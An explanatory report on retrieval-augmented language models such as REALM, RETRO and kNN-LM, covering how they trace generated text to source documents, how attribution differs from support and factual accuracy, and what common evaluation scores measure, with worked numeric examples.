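# Language Models That Retrieve Text Spans: Tracing Output to Its Sources, and the Effect on Accuracy

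## What it means to trace generated text to a source

A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Most language models generate text using only their weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, without searching any documents. A retrieval-augmented language model also searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, while it produces an answer. Some of these systems copy spans, or runs of consecutive words, from the corpus directly into the answer. They record the document and position each span came from, so a reader can trace a copied phrase to its source.

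*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on linking generated text to evidence, 96 of them from 2024 alone. Most of the papers cite large units of text, with 43% citing whole documents and 40% citing paragraphs, while only 2% cite single tokens. Systems that copy spans are at the fine-grained end of this range. How useful their links are depends on how the system chose its words, and understanding that requires first looking at a model that retrieves nothing.

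### How a language model picks the next token

A token is a word or a fragment of one, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens of thousands or more. The text so far, the prefix, passes through a many-layered neural network that turns it into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model also holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum is the dot product, and it is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. A function called the softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval is Accurate Generation*, write the whole step as

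$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \frac{\exp\big(E_p(x_{<i}) \cdot E_c(x_i)\big)}{\sum_{x' \in V} \exp\big(E_p(x_{<i}) \cdot E_c(x')\big)}$$

where $E_p(x_{<i})$ is the vector of the prefix, $E_c(x_i)$ the vector of the candidate token, and $V$ the vocabulary.

Suppose the prefix is "George Harrison's first solo album came out in November" and the vocabulary contains only "1968", "1969" and "1970", with scores of 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. The model picks the most likely token, or picks one at random with these probabilities, then adds it to the prefix and repeats the process.

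Nothing in this calculation refers to a document. The vocabulary vector for "1968" is the same whether the prefix concerns an album, a war or somebody's birthday. A great many training texts each had a small part in shaping that vector and the network that produced the prefix vector. Researchers call what a model can state in this way its parametric knowledge, after the model's parameters, or weights. Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, list the lack of a traceable source among the basic weaknesses of such models, because it makes their output hard to check and the effect of a particular training text hard to find and remove. Some methods estimate, after the fact, which training texts influenced an output, but Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language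 Models*, note that these methods may flag texts with no bearing on the output's content.

Cao and colleagues point out that the formula is asymmetric. It uses a deep network to process the whole prefix but only a lookup table to represent the tokens. The formula would also work if the table's entries were phrases as they occur in particular documents, and each entry could then be traced to its source location.

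### Searching by vector similarity

To build such a table, the system uses an encoder (another neural network, or the language model itself) to turn each passage, phrase or token in its context into a vector, which it stores together with whatever the vector represents. It then encodes each incoming query and looks for the nearest stored vectors. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used search toolkit from Meta, uses the term "embedding contract" for what the encoder and the index each have to do. The encoder has to place related items close together, or even a perfect search will return the wrong text. The index has to find the nearest vectors as accurately as it can.

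Which stored vector is "nearest" to a query depends on the measure. For the query (1, 0) and the stored vectors (1, 0) and (3, 3), the first is nearest by ordinary distance because it coincides with the query, but the second has the larger dot product, 3 against 1. The next-token formula uses the dot product, so a system that picks phrases the way a model picks tokens must find the stored vector with the largest one, a task known as maximum inner product search. This task can be converted into a search by distance. Each stored vector *y* gets one extra entry, √(α² − |y|²), where α is at least the length of the longest stored vector, and the query *x* gets an extra entry of zero. The squared distance between the extended vectors is |x|² + α² − 2x·y. Only the last term varies from one stored vector to another, so the vector at the smallest distance has the largest dot product. *Asymmetric LSH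 (ALSH) for Sublinear Time Maximum Inner Product Search (MIPS)* (2014) used a similar transformation to obtain the first method for the problem whose search time provably grows more slowly than the number of stored vectors.

Search speed matters because the tables are large. The phrase index of Cao and colleagues has 137,101,097 entries, and their system searches it each time it selects a phrase. A hundred million vectors of 768 four-byte numbers would fill about 300 gigabytes, and comparing the query with every vector is slow. According to Douze and colleagues, more sophisticated exact methods do no better than this in high dimensions. Large systems therefore use approximate search. They compress the vectors and skip most of them, for instance by grouping them into clusters beforehand and searching only the few clusters nearest the query. The quality of the search is usually measured by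 recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours that it returns, which users balance against time and memory.

Approximate search does limited harm to tracing. If the search misses the best passage, it returns a less suitable one and the answer may be worse, but the address attached to the returned passage is still correct.

### Three places where retrieved text can enter

Asai and colleagues describe a purely parametric model as a function of the input, y = f(x), and a retrieval-augmented model as a function of the input and retrieved text, y = f(x, z). They classify retrieval-augmented models by where *z* enters, and the record that can be kept of the output's sources depends a good deal on this.

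Systems most commonly add retrieved text to the model's input. The system searches once or periodically, puts the passages it finds before the question, and lets the model write freely from them. This is in-context retrieval, the core of what most people mean by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It works with any model that accepts text, though the longer prompt uses more memory and computing time. The system can log exactly which passages were in the prompt, but the log doesn't show which passage, if any, led to a given word, because the model still draws each token from its own vocabulary by the formula above, and its parametric knowledge affects every step. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* that the passages only "softly" bias the output, with no reliable guarantee of faithful attribution. A model can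 write citation markers into its answer, but it generates them the same way as the rest of the text.

Retrieved text can also enter the model's inner layers, as in RETRO, the best-known example. The system encodes document chunks separately, and extra attention layers mix those encodings into the model's intermediate vectors. This method can use many chunks without lengthening the prompt, but it requires changing the architecture and training the new layers. As with in-context retrieval, the system can record which chunks were available to the model for each stretch of output, but the model still chooses tokens from a vocabulary whose entries aren't linked to locations in a source.

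The third place is the choice of output. The system retrieves a token or phrase that followed a similar context in the corpus and enters it as a candidate continuation. kNN-LM does this with single tokens and Copy-Generator with phrases. The record of the source can then attach to the words themselves. If a system selects a whole phrase from its index, the document and position come with it. If it mixes two probability distributions, one from the model and one from the retrieved tokens, the record can show only how much of a word's probability came from the corpus. For example, if the model gives "1968" a probability of 0.6, the retrieved tokens give it 0.9, and the system mixes them in equal parts, the result is 0.75, of which 0.45 came from the corpus, perhaps from several documents. A table with an entry for every token or phrase is also far larger than one with an entry for every passage.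 *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that mixing probabilities, like a longer prompt and unlike changes to inner layers, can work with a model that outsiders reach only through an interface, provided the interface reveals the model's output scores.

### Four properties of a traced sentence

A link between a sentence and a document invites a reader to believe several things at once, and they come apart easily.

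Provenance is the document and position from which the system copied or retrieved a piece of output. Finding the same words in a document does not establish that the output came from it. Worledge and colleagues define an "exact match" test, which a source passes if it contains the words verbatim. For a common phrase, thousands of documents that had nothing to do with the output will pass.

A source supports a claim if the source, read in context, backs it. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, test this by asking whether an ordinary hearer would agree to the statement "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the sentence. Their example is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and dates his debut solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, to November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison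 was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes even though the paragraph never mentions his age, so a source can support a claim without using the same words.

An attribution is faithful if the source it names influenced the output, rather than merely agreeing with it. Worledge and colleagues call the first kind of link contributive and the second corroborative. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard for a faithful citation, requiring that the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. This report uses only the causal condition, because a source can influence a statement without supporting it.

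A claim is factually accurate if it is true, whether or not its source supports it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave factual accuracy out of their test and treat source quality as a separate question.

The table lists some ways the sentence "George Harrison's first solo album came out in November 1968" and its link to one source might have been produced. The first column of answers concerns the date, which is the most important part of the sentence.

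| What happened | Provenance: date copied from the linked source | Support | Faithful attribution | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system copied the date from the paragraph on Harrison | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| It copied "November 1968" from a page on the Beatles' *White Album*, which appeared in the same month | yes | no | yes | yes |
| It read the Harrison paragraph in its prompt, relied on it, and generated the date afresh | no | yes | yes | yes |
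| It wrote the sentence from parametric knowledge, and a later search found the Harrison paragraph | no | yes | no | yes |
| It copied the date from the Harrison paragraph but would have written the same date without it | yes | yes | doubtful | yes |
| The paragraph had a misprint, "1969", and the system copied that | yes | yes | yes | no |

The problem in the *White Album* example occurs only in systems that copy text. Every word can be traced to its exact source and the claim is true, but a reader who follows the link finds nothing about Harrison's solo work. Wallat and colleagues worry about the problem in the later-search example, which they call post-rationalization: a model answers from memory and then cites a document that fits. Someone who sees only the answer and the citation cannot tell whether the model used the document, because the text is the same either way.

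The entry is "doubtful" because it is unclear what counts as influence. The system took the date from the paragraph, but deleting the paragraph would not have changed the output. Influence is also harder to trace in generated text because each token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured how much each part of the input contributed to a model's next token on 120 questions, and attributed 29% to the model's own earlier words and 25% to the question. A source that determined the first words of a sentence may therefore affect the rest only through those words. Nguyen concludes that a figure for influence is meaningless until one specifies which output it should explain and which inputs can receive credit.

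*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case similar to the misprint, in a biography from the search service PerplexityAI. The biography said a film producer had won "various" awards for directing the film *Kick*. Wikipedia made the claim in nearly the same words, but a table on Wikipedia listed only one award, and the news article behind the claim did not support it.

### What the usual scores measure

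Papers on these systems rarely measure all four properties. They mostly report three scores.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. It is *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but the score depends on both how often the model is right and how confident it is. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a simple two-way choice that a model always makes with the same confidence. By their formula, a model that is right 80% of the time and always 99% confident has a perplexity of about 2.5, while one that is right 70% of the time and 70% confident has a perplexity of about 1.8, so the less accurate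 model gets the better score. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in generated text about science, where models trained under a privacy constraint often produced text with lower perplexity but more factual errors than the unconstrained model did.

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compares a body of generated text with a body of human text. A language model turns each text into a vector, a clustering algorithm groups the vectors, and the score reflects how similarly the human and generated texts are distributed across the groups. The score runs from near 0 to 1, often printed as a percentage, and falls when a model writes things people would not write or fails to cover the variety of what they do write. The procedure does not check facts, and Pillutla and colleagues list verifiability as a separate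 property. Text copied from human authors has a clear advantage on this score, whether or not the combined pieces make a true statement.

FActScore comes closest to measuring whether a text's claims are true. Min and colleagues break a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and compute the percentage that a chosen reference supports. When their human annotators checked biographies against English Wikipedia, the ChatGPT of the time scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI scored 71.5%. The score weights every fact equally and does not count omissions or refusals, so a model can raise it by writing less or declining hard questions. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that automated versions give credit for supported claims that are irrelevant to the question. Removing such claims lowered a related score by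 4 to 15 percentage points for models that answered at length.

FActScore measures whether a reference supports a text's claims, which matters especially for systems that copy. Min and colleagues remark that PerplexityAI would have scored 100% if it had simply copied from the correct Wikipedia page. When a system retrieves from Wikipedia and researchers grade it against Wikipedia, the system has access to the text used to grade it. A high score is evidence that it copied relevant passages accurately, but it is evidence of truth only as far as Wikipedia is right.

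## REALM and RETRO, where retrieved documents guide the prediction

REALM (Google, 2020) and RETRO (DeepMind, 2021) made retrieval part of a language model's training. REALM adds a retrieved passage to the model's input, while RETRO feeds retrieved text into the model's inner layers. Neither produces running text by copying, so a reader tracing an answer gets a list of documents, sometimes with scores. Researchers have largely moved on to other designs, but REALM and RETRO are good examples for judging how useful such a list is.

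### How REALM combines its documents

*REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) builds on BERT, an earlier Google model trained to predict hidden tokens in sentences. Given "The ___ is the currency of the UK", BERT can produce "pound" only if its weights hold the fact. REALM first searches Wikipedia, then uses the passages it finds to predict the word.

Let *x* be the input, *y* the missing word or the answer to a question, and *z* a document. REALM computes the probability of *y* as

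$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(y \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid x)$$

The term p(z|x) is the probability of retrieving document z for input x. The retriever turns the input and every document into vectors, and a softmax over their dot products gives each document its probability. The term p(y|z,x) is the probability of answer y given the input and that document. A separate network computes it from the input and document joined into a single sequence. The sum averages these predictions, weighting each by its document's retrieval probability.

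A "document" here is a passage of at most 288 word fragments. Guu and colleagues split the December 2018 English Wikipedia into just over 13 million such passages. Summing over all of them would be far too slow, so REALM sums over only the most probable few. It uses eight candidates in training, one of them empty, and five when it answers questions.

Suppose the question is when George Harrison's first solo album came out, and the system retrieves only two passages. A general passage on the Beatles has a retrieval probability of 0.6, and with it the model gives "1968" a probability of 0.2. A passage on *Wonderwall Music* has a retrieval probability of 0.4, and with it the model gives "1968" a probability of 0.9. The total is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.12 + 0.36 = 0.48. The album passage supplies 0.36 of that 0.48, or 75%, although the retriever ranked it lower. In general, a document's share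 in an answer is

$$p(z \mid y, x) = \frac{p(y \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

### How hidden words train the retriever

Guu and colleagues train REALM's retriever without relevance labels, by adjusting the whole system to make the hidden word more probable. Each training step raises or lowers a document's relevance score in proportion to p(z|y,x) − p(z|x), the document's share of the probability given to the correct answer minus its retrieval probability. This difference is 0.75 − 0.40 = +0.35 for the album passage and 0.25 − 0.60 = −0.35 for the Beatles passage. The retriever will then rank the album passage higher for similar questions.

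The method works only if predicting the hidden words requires outside knowledge. A model can restore a missing "of" from grammar alone, without help from any passage. Guu and colleagues therefore hid names and dates, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969". With this change, the model answered 38.2% of the development questions correctly, compared with 32.3% when they hid tokens at random, as BERT's training does. When no retrieval is necessary, credit can go to the empty candidate, which they call the null document. They also excluded the passage that each training sentence came from, because otherwise the retriever would learn to look for exact copies of the sentence.

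Every training step also changes the network that encodes the documents, so the stored vectors immediately go out of date. A second job, running alongside the training, re-encoded all 13 million passages and rebuilt the index about once every 500 steps. Between rebuilds, REALM used the old index only to pick candidate passages, then recomputed their probabilities with the current network. When Guu and colleagues let the index get 30 times as stale, accuracy fell from 38.2% to 28.7%, below the 31.3% of a baseline without any of REALM's training.

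The REALM team tested the finished system on open-domain question answering, where a model receives a question and no accompanying text. An answer counts as correct if it exactly matches an accepted one. The main test, Natural Questions, consists of real Google queries with answers of at most five tokens.

| System | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | CuratedTREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
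| T5, largest version | 11.3 billion | 34.5% | 37.4% | not tested |
| ORQA | 330 million | 33.3% | 36.4% | 30.1% |
| REALM, hidden words in Wikipedia sentences | 330 million | 39.2% | 40.2% | 46.8% |
| REALM, hidden words in news sentences | 330 million | 40.4% | 40.7% | 42.9% |

ORQA is a fairer comparison than T5 because it also retrieves from Wikipedia and shares REALM's size, fine-tuning data and settings. It lacks REALM's training on hidden words, so the seven-point gap on Natural Questions measures what that training adds. T5 answers from its weights alone. REALM beat it with about a thirtieth of the parameters, but that count excludes the 13 million passages REALM retrieves from. None of these scores measures whether the retrieved passage supported the answer.

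### What a document's share means

The share describes the model's own calculation exactly, which is more than most retrieval systems offer, but it is easy to overinterpret.

When REALM fills in a blank, the retrieved passages don't show where the word came from, because the model scores its vocabulary as BERT does, and a passage can make a word more likely without containing it. The question-answering version instead scores spans inside the retrieved passages and returns the best answer string, so the system could display where each short answer appears in the documents. An answer may still not have a single source, because its probability adds up every occurrence of the string in every retrieved passage, and a string such as "1968" may occur in all five.

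The share also doesn't measure causal influence. The Beatles passage gets 25% of the credit for "1968", even though it lowered the probability of that answer. If the system had retrieved only the album passage, the probability would have been 0.9 instead of 0.48. The share doesn't account for the model's parametric knowledge either. Suppose the model would have given "1968" a probability of 0.2 with an empty document. The Beatles passage then added nothing to what the model already knew, but it still gets 25% of the credit.

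Guu and colleagues also define retrieval utility as log p(y|z,x) minus log p(y|∅,x), where ∅ is the null document. Under the same supposition, it is zero for the Beatles passage and about 1.5 for the album passage. They used it to track training progress, but it would help a reader more than the share does because it compares the prediction with and without the document.

In one of the REALM paper's examples, the model must predict the missing word "Fermat" in a sentence about drawing an equilateral triangle with a straightedge and compass, which is possible because 3 is a Fermat prime. BERT gave the word a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. With a passage explaining that 257 is a Fermat prime, REALM gave it a probability of 1.0, but the average over all the retrieved candidates, weighted by retrieval probability, was only 0.129. The retrieval probability of that passage was therefore at most 0.129,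 and most of the weight went to candidates that helped little.

Changing the corpus is a more direct test of whether retrieved documents influence the prediction. Guu and colleagues replaced REALM's Wikipedia snapshot with one from January 2020, without retraining the model. For the sentence "Jennifer ___ formed the production company Excellent Cadaver", REALM now ranked "Lawrence" first, with a probability of 0.13, because Wikipedia had gained a page on the company in 2019. For "___ is the prime minister of United Kingdom", it predicted "Thatcher" with both snapshots. They suspect the model had memorized her name because it appears so often in Wikipedia. A log of that prediction would still have listed retrieved passages, even though they may not have influenced it.

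### How RETRO works

Rebuilding an index every few hundred steps is feasible with 13 million passages but impractical with billions. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer), which works at that larger scale and so uses a retriever that never changes.

RETRO handles text in chunks of 64 tokens. To build the database, the system passes each chunk of the corpus through BERT and averages the resulting vectors to get the chunk's key. It stores the key with the chunk and its continuation, the next 64 tokens of the same document. BERT is frozen, so its weights never change during training and the keys stay valid. This let the researchers look up the neighbours of all their training text once, in advance.

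When RETRO finishes writing a chunk, it encodes that chunk in the same way and retrieves the stored chunks with the nearest keys, called neighbours, along with their continuations. During training, it retrieves two neighbours per chunk. If the chunk describes Harrison's work in 1968, a neighbour might be another account of the same months, and its continuation might mention the release of the album. RETRO can then use 256 tokens of retrieved text while it writes the next 64. It writes the first chunk of a text without retrieval because there is no earlier chunk to search with. In training, RETRO discards neighbours from the document it is training on, since these could contain the words it has to predict.

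The retrieved text enters by a mechanism called chunked cross-attention. A small two-layer network, the encoder, turns every retrieved token into a vector. At every third layer of the main model, starting from the sixth, the model takes its vector *h* for the current position and computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Y K Q^{\top} h)\, Y V$$

Each row of *Y* is an encoded retrieved token, and *K*, *Q* and *V* are learned matrices. The expression inside the softmax scores how relevant each retrieved token is to the current position. The softmax turns these scores into weights, and the model adds the weighted average of the retrieved tokens' vectors to *h*. The mechanism is "chunked" because each position attends only to the neighbours of the preceding chunk. After its last layer, the model scores the tokens in its own vocabulary in the usual way.

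Borgeaud and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 172 million to 7.5 billion parameters. The models retrieved from 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion during testing, when the index took up 93 terabytes. The largest RETRO model predicted most subsets of the Pile, a varied collection of texts, better than Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion). On mathematics problems and technical chat logs, it did no better than a model of similar size without retrieval.

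On a test set of Wikipedia articles, retrieving from Wikipedia lowered the perplexity of a smaller model from 22.96 to 18.97. Retrieving from the full corpus lowered it to 3.92, but Borgeaud and colleagues warn that this corpus contained parts of the test articles. On Natural Questions, the largest RETRO scored 45.5%, against 30.4% for a similar model without retrieval and 51.4% for Fusion-in-Decoder, a competing system that also encoded its retrieved text. Later work on Copy-Generator and phrase retrieval used RETRO as a baseline.

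### What a log of RETRO's searches contains

RETRO can record which chunks it retrieved, and from which documents, for every 64 tokens of output after the opening chunk. Borgeaud and colleagues say this makes the model more interpretable, because a user can inspect the retrieved chunks or replace them. They print samples of the output beside the retrieved chunks and colour each word by the length of the matching run of text it belongs to. The colours come from comparing the two texts afterwards, because the model has no separate copying step to record.

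Attention weights don't show which retrieved text a word depends on. Each weight describes how one layer mixed its vectors, and the model performs many more computations between that layer and the choice of a word. The model's ordinary attention layers also carry information forward from earlier chunks, so a word may depend on any neighbour retrieved so far.

Two of RETRO's printed samples show that a log of retrieved passages can identify the source of the output in one case and list a passage that doesn't support it in another. Given the opening lines of *Hamlet*, RETRO retrieved copies of the play and continued the scene almost word for word, so the copies are plainly the source. With retrieval switched off, it invented dialogue and ended with one character repeating "Approach me not". Given the opening of a text about beavers, RETRO stayed on the subject, while the version without retrieval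 moved on to frogs and kangaroos. But RETRO also wrote that beavers use "their sharp teeth to gnaw at rocks and cut trees". In a retrieved passage, beavers pick up rocks and sticks, and gnaw at trees. RETRO seems to have merged the two statements. A log would correctly list the passage as consulted, even though it doesn't support the claim that beavers gnaw at rocks.

Borgeaud and colleagues also suggest that operators could deal with private or offensive material by deleting it from the database. This stops the system from retrieving the text, but RETRO's weights are trained on the same corpus, so the model may still have memorized it. The paper proposes privacy-preserving training for anyone who needs a guarantee.

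### How much of the gain comes from shared words

Matching RETRO's output against its neighbours afterwards will recover much of what it took from them if it mostly repeats their wording, but will miss a lot if it restates their facts in different words. Researchers studied this question to find out whether RETRO generalizes or merely copies, but their measurements apply here too.

Borgeaud and colleagues looked at chunks of test text that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the closest training text. RETRO still predicted these chunks better than a model without retrieval, so the researchers concluded that copying could not fully explain the improvement. Retrieval also improved predictions on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after they collected the corpus.

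Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) objected in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* that a chunk can share many short runs with its neighbours and still pass this filter. They built their own RETRO and sorted individual tokens by overlap. If the text to be predicted is "appeared in November 1968" and a neighbour contains "came out in November 1968", then "1968" has an overlap of three, because it completes a three-token run that also occurs in the neighbour. "November" has an overlap of two, "in" has one, and "appeared" has none.

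Norlund and colleagues then compared the loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity, with retrieval on and off. Retrieval cut the loss by 11% overall, by 42% on computer code, which is highly repetitive, and by 3% on Wikipedia. Nearly all of the reduction came from tokens that overlapped with a neighbour. Tokens without overlap became slightly harder to predict on balance. With an overlap of five, the loss was 6% of its value for tokens without overlap, and they describe the model as entering a "copy mode". Their model was one of the smaller sizes and their dataset was about 2.5% as large as DeepMind's, so larger versions may make better use of retrieved text they cannot copy.

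The same research group then tested the idea by changing the search method. In *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) found that the benefit of a neighbour correlated more strongly with the number of shared tokens (a rank correlation of 0.49) than with vector similarity (0.33). Without retraining the model, they replaced the vector search with BM25, an older method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Perplexity was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with vector search and 8.95 with BM25. They measured how well the model predicted existing text, but did not examine the text it generated freely.

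Overlap between the input and its retrieved neighbours also matters during training. In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) added RETRO's layers to a 345-million-parameter model and limited how many tokens the neighbours could share with the 64-token input chunk. With a limit of 32 or below, the model hardly learned to use retrieved text. With higher limits, perplexity dropped from about 10 to below 6. Replacing some of the retrieved text with machine-written paraphrases of the input let the model reach its best perplexity with roughly 40% less training, but that perplexity was slightly worse than without the paraphrases.

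These results are strong evidence that RETRO's advantage in perplexity comes mainly from words that appear in the neighbours. They are weaker evidence that it copies blindly, because a model that used the neighbours sensibly would also gain on overlapping tokens. For example, a passage that supplies the date of an album will normally contain that date. For tracing, this means that comparing the output with the neighbours will often find the words that retrieval helped to predict. It will also find words that the model would have produced anyway, such as "in" and "the", which occur in almost any passage.

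### RETRO++, InstructRetro and factual accuracy

Perplexity is a poor measure of whether generated text is true. For *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) rebuilt RETRO at sizes up to 9.5 billion parameters and compared it with GPT-style models trained on the same 330 billion tokens. In one test, they had 1.5-billion-parameter models continue a set of prompts, then automatically checked the continuations against reference texts.

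Retrieval lowered the share of names and other entities that the procedure counted as errors from 39.9% to 37.4%, and raised the share of continuations that the reference supported from 12.9% to 16.7%, when the prompts were factually correct and the models always chose the most likely token. When the models picked at random from the likelier tokens, the differences almost vanished (52.4% against 52.1% for errors, 2.9% against 3.1% for support). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, RETRO chose the true answer 24.8% of the time and GPT 23.4%. Wang and colleagues call the improvement in factual accuracy moderate, which seems too strong for the results with random sampling.

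A test of toxic language gives better evidence that the retrieved text influences the output. GPT produced toxic continuations for 37% of prompts. RETRO did so for about 40% when it retrieved from its training corpus and 35% when it retrieved from Wikipedia. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the corpus. This kind of experiment shows that a whole collection influences the output, but it doesn't show which passage affected which sentence.

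Wang and colleagues got the largest improvement by changing where the retrieved text entered the model. Their own RETRO scored 40.9% on Natural Questions after fine-tuning. They then moved the best passage into the main model's prompt and left the others in the encoder, and this variant, RETRO++, scored 54.1%. A GPT model fine-tuned with passages in its prompt scored 50.9%, so RETRO's special layers still helped a little, but putting the passage in the prompt as ordinary text helped far more.

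In the sequel, *InstructRetro*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) added RETRO's layers to a GPT model with 43 billion parameters, bringing it to 48 billion, and trained it on another 100 billion tokens while it retrieved from 1.2 trillion. They then trained it to follow instructions and compared it with a GPT model that had gone through the same stages without retrieval. Both models received the relevant passages in their prompts.

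With the RETRO encoder switched off, InstructRetro scored on average 7% higher than the GPT model on short-answer and reading tests, 10% higher on questions needing longer answers, and 16% higher on summaries (all relative gains). Switching the encoder on made almost no difference, with a score of 38.6% on Natural Questions against 38.9% without it. Training with retrieval had apparently made the model better at using passages in a prompt, even without the encoder. The encoder may have made so little difference partly because the instruction training also ran with it off. The main experiments covered question answering and summarizing and had no separate test of factual accuracy, so they don't show that InstructRetro makes fewer false statements in free writing.

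With the encoder off, the per-chunk log of neighbours disappears too. The only sources left to record are the passages in the prompt.

### Retrieval after RETRO

Most later work has kept the large corpus and dropped the special layers. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) describes a 380-billion-word collection whose passages go directly to the model. The collection matched or outperformed Google Search as a source of passages on every benchmark in the study.

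*Revela* (2025) builds on REALM's way of training a retriever. While the language model predicts the next token of one document, it also attends to the other documents in the same training batch, with weights that the retriever sets. Better weights improve the predictions, so the retriever learns without labels, as in REALM. Because the candidates come from the batch, *Revela* avoids REALM's problem of an index that keeps going stale.

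*Retrieval from Within* (2026) is closer to RETRO. Its model has an encoder and a decoder of four billion parameters each, and the decoder's cross-attention searches by scoring text chunks that the encoder has processed in advance. The retrieval training adjusts only 64 special tokens added to the query and 272 weights that combine the scores, about 164,000 parameters in all. *UNREAL* (2026) also uses one frozen network for retrieval and generation, with a small trained component for queries. Such systems use the same internal vectors to find a chunk and to write from it. This ties the search more closely to the writing than a frozen BERT could, but it still yields only a record of chunks, with no source position for each word.

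Even an accurate record of this kind leaves open how much the retrieved passages influenced the output. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch and put five retrieved passages in the prompt at test time. This let them compare passages the model had never seen with passages from its own training data. For the larger models, the familiar passages gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of the new ones. A passage can evidently help a model state something its weights already partly hold, which makes it hard to separate the passage's contribution from that of the weights.

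## kNN-LM, where similar stored contexts help choose the next token

kNN-LM, from researchers at Stanford and Facebook, uses retrieved text to change the model's scores for the next token, whereas REALM and RETRO retrieve text before the model scores its vocabulary and leave the scoring itself unchanged. Before each new token, kNN-LM searches a corpus for contexts similar to the current one and makes the tokens that followed them more likely. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) starts from the hypothesis that language models are better at recognizing similar contexts than at predicting what follows them. Any English speaker can tell that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" should have nearly the same continuations, even without knowing what those are.

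### Building and searching the datastore

kNN-LM runs an already trained language model once over a corpus, without training it further, and saves one entry for every token. The entry's key is the vector that the model computes for the text before the token, and its value is the token itself. For example, one entry from "George Harrison was born in Liverpool" has the vector for "George Harrison was born in" as its key and "Liverpool" as its value. The datastore for WikiText-103, a standard benchmark made of Wikipedia articles, has 103 million entries, one for each training token. If the system also saves each token's position, every entry can be traced to its place in the corpus.

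To generate a token, kNN-LM computes the same kind of vector for the prefix *x*, written f(x), and retrieves the entries with the nearest keys (1,024 of them in the main experiments). A softmax over the negative distances turns these neighbours into a probability distribution:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, v_i = y} e^{-d(k_i,\, f(x))}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d(k_j,\, f(x))}}$$

Here $k_i$ is the key of neighbour *i*, $v_i$ is its value, and *d* is the squared distance between two vectors. The numerator adds up the neighbours that propose token *y*, and the denominator adds up all of them. A token that no neighbour proposes gets a probability of zero. The system then mixes this distribution with the model's own:

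$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

kNN-LM multiplies the retrieved distribution by an interpolation weight λ, and the model's own distribution by 1 − λ. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a λ of 0.25 worked best on WikiText-103. When they applied a model to a different kind of text from the one it was trained on, with a datastore of that kind of text, the best value was 0.65.

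### A neighbour's share of a token

Suppose the prefix is "Barack Obama was born in", the search returns three neighbours, the base model gives "Hawaii" a probability of 0.2, and λ is 0.25.

| Stored context | Next token | Distance | e^(−distance) | Weight among neighbours | Share of the final probability of "Hawaii" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Obama's birthplace is" | Hawaii | 1 | 0.368 | 0.665 | 49% |
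| "Obama began his political career in" | Illinois | 2 | 0.135 | 0.245 | 0% |
| "The couple spent their honeymoon in" | Hawaii | 3 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 7% |
| None (the model's own prediction) | | | | | 44% |

The neighbours together give "Hawaii" a probability of 0.665 + 0.090 = 0.755. With λ = 0.25 and a probability of 0.2 from the language model, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.755 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.189 + 0.150, or about 0.34. In general, a neighbour's share of the final probability of the token it proposes is λ times its weight among the neighbours, divided by that final probability.

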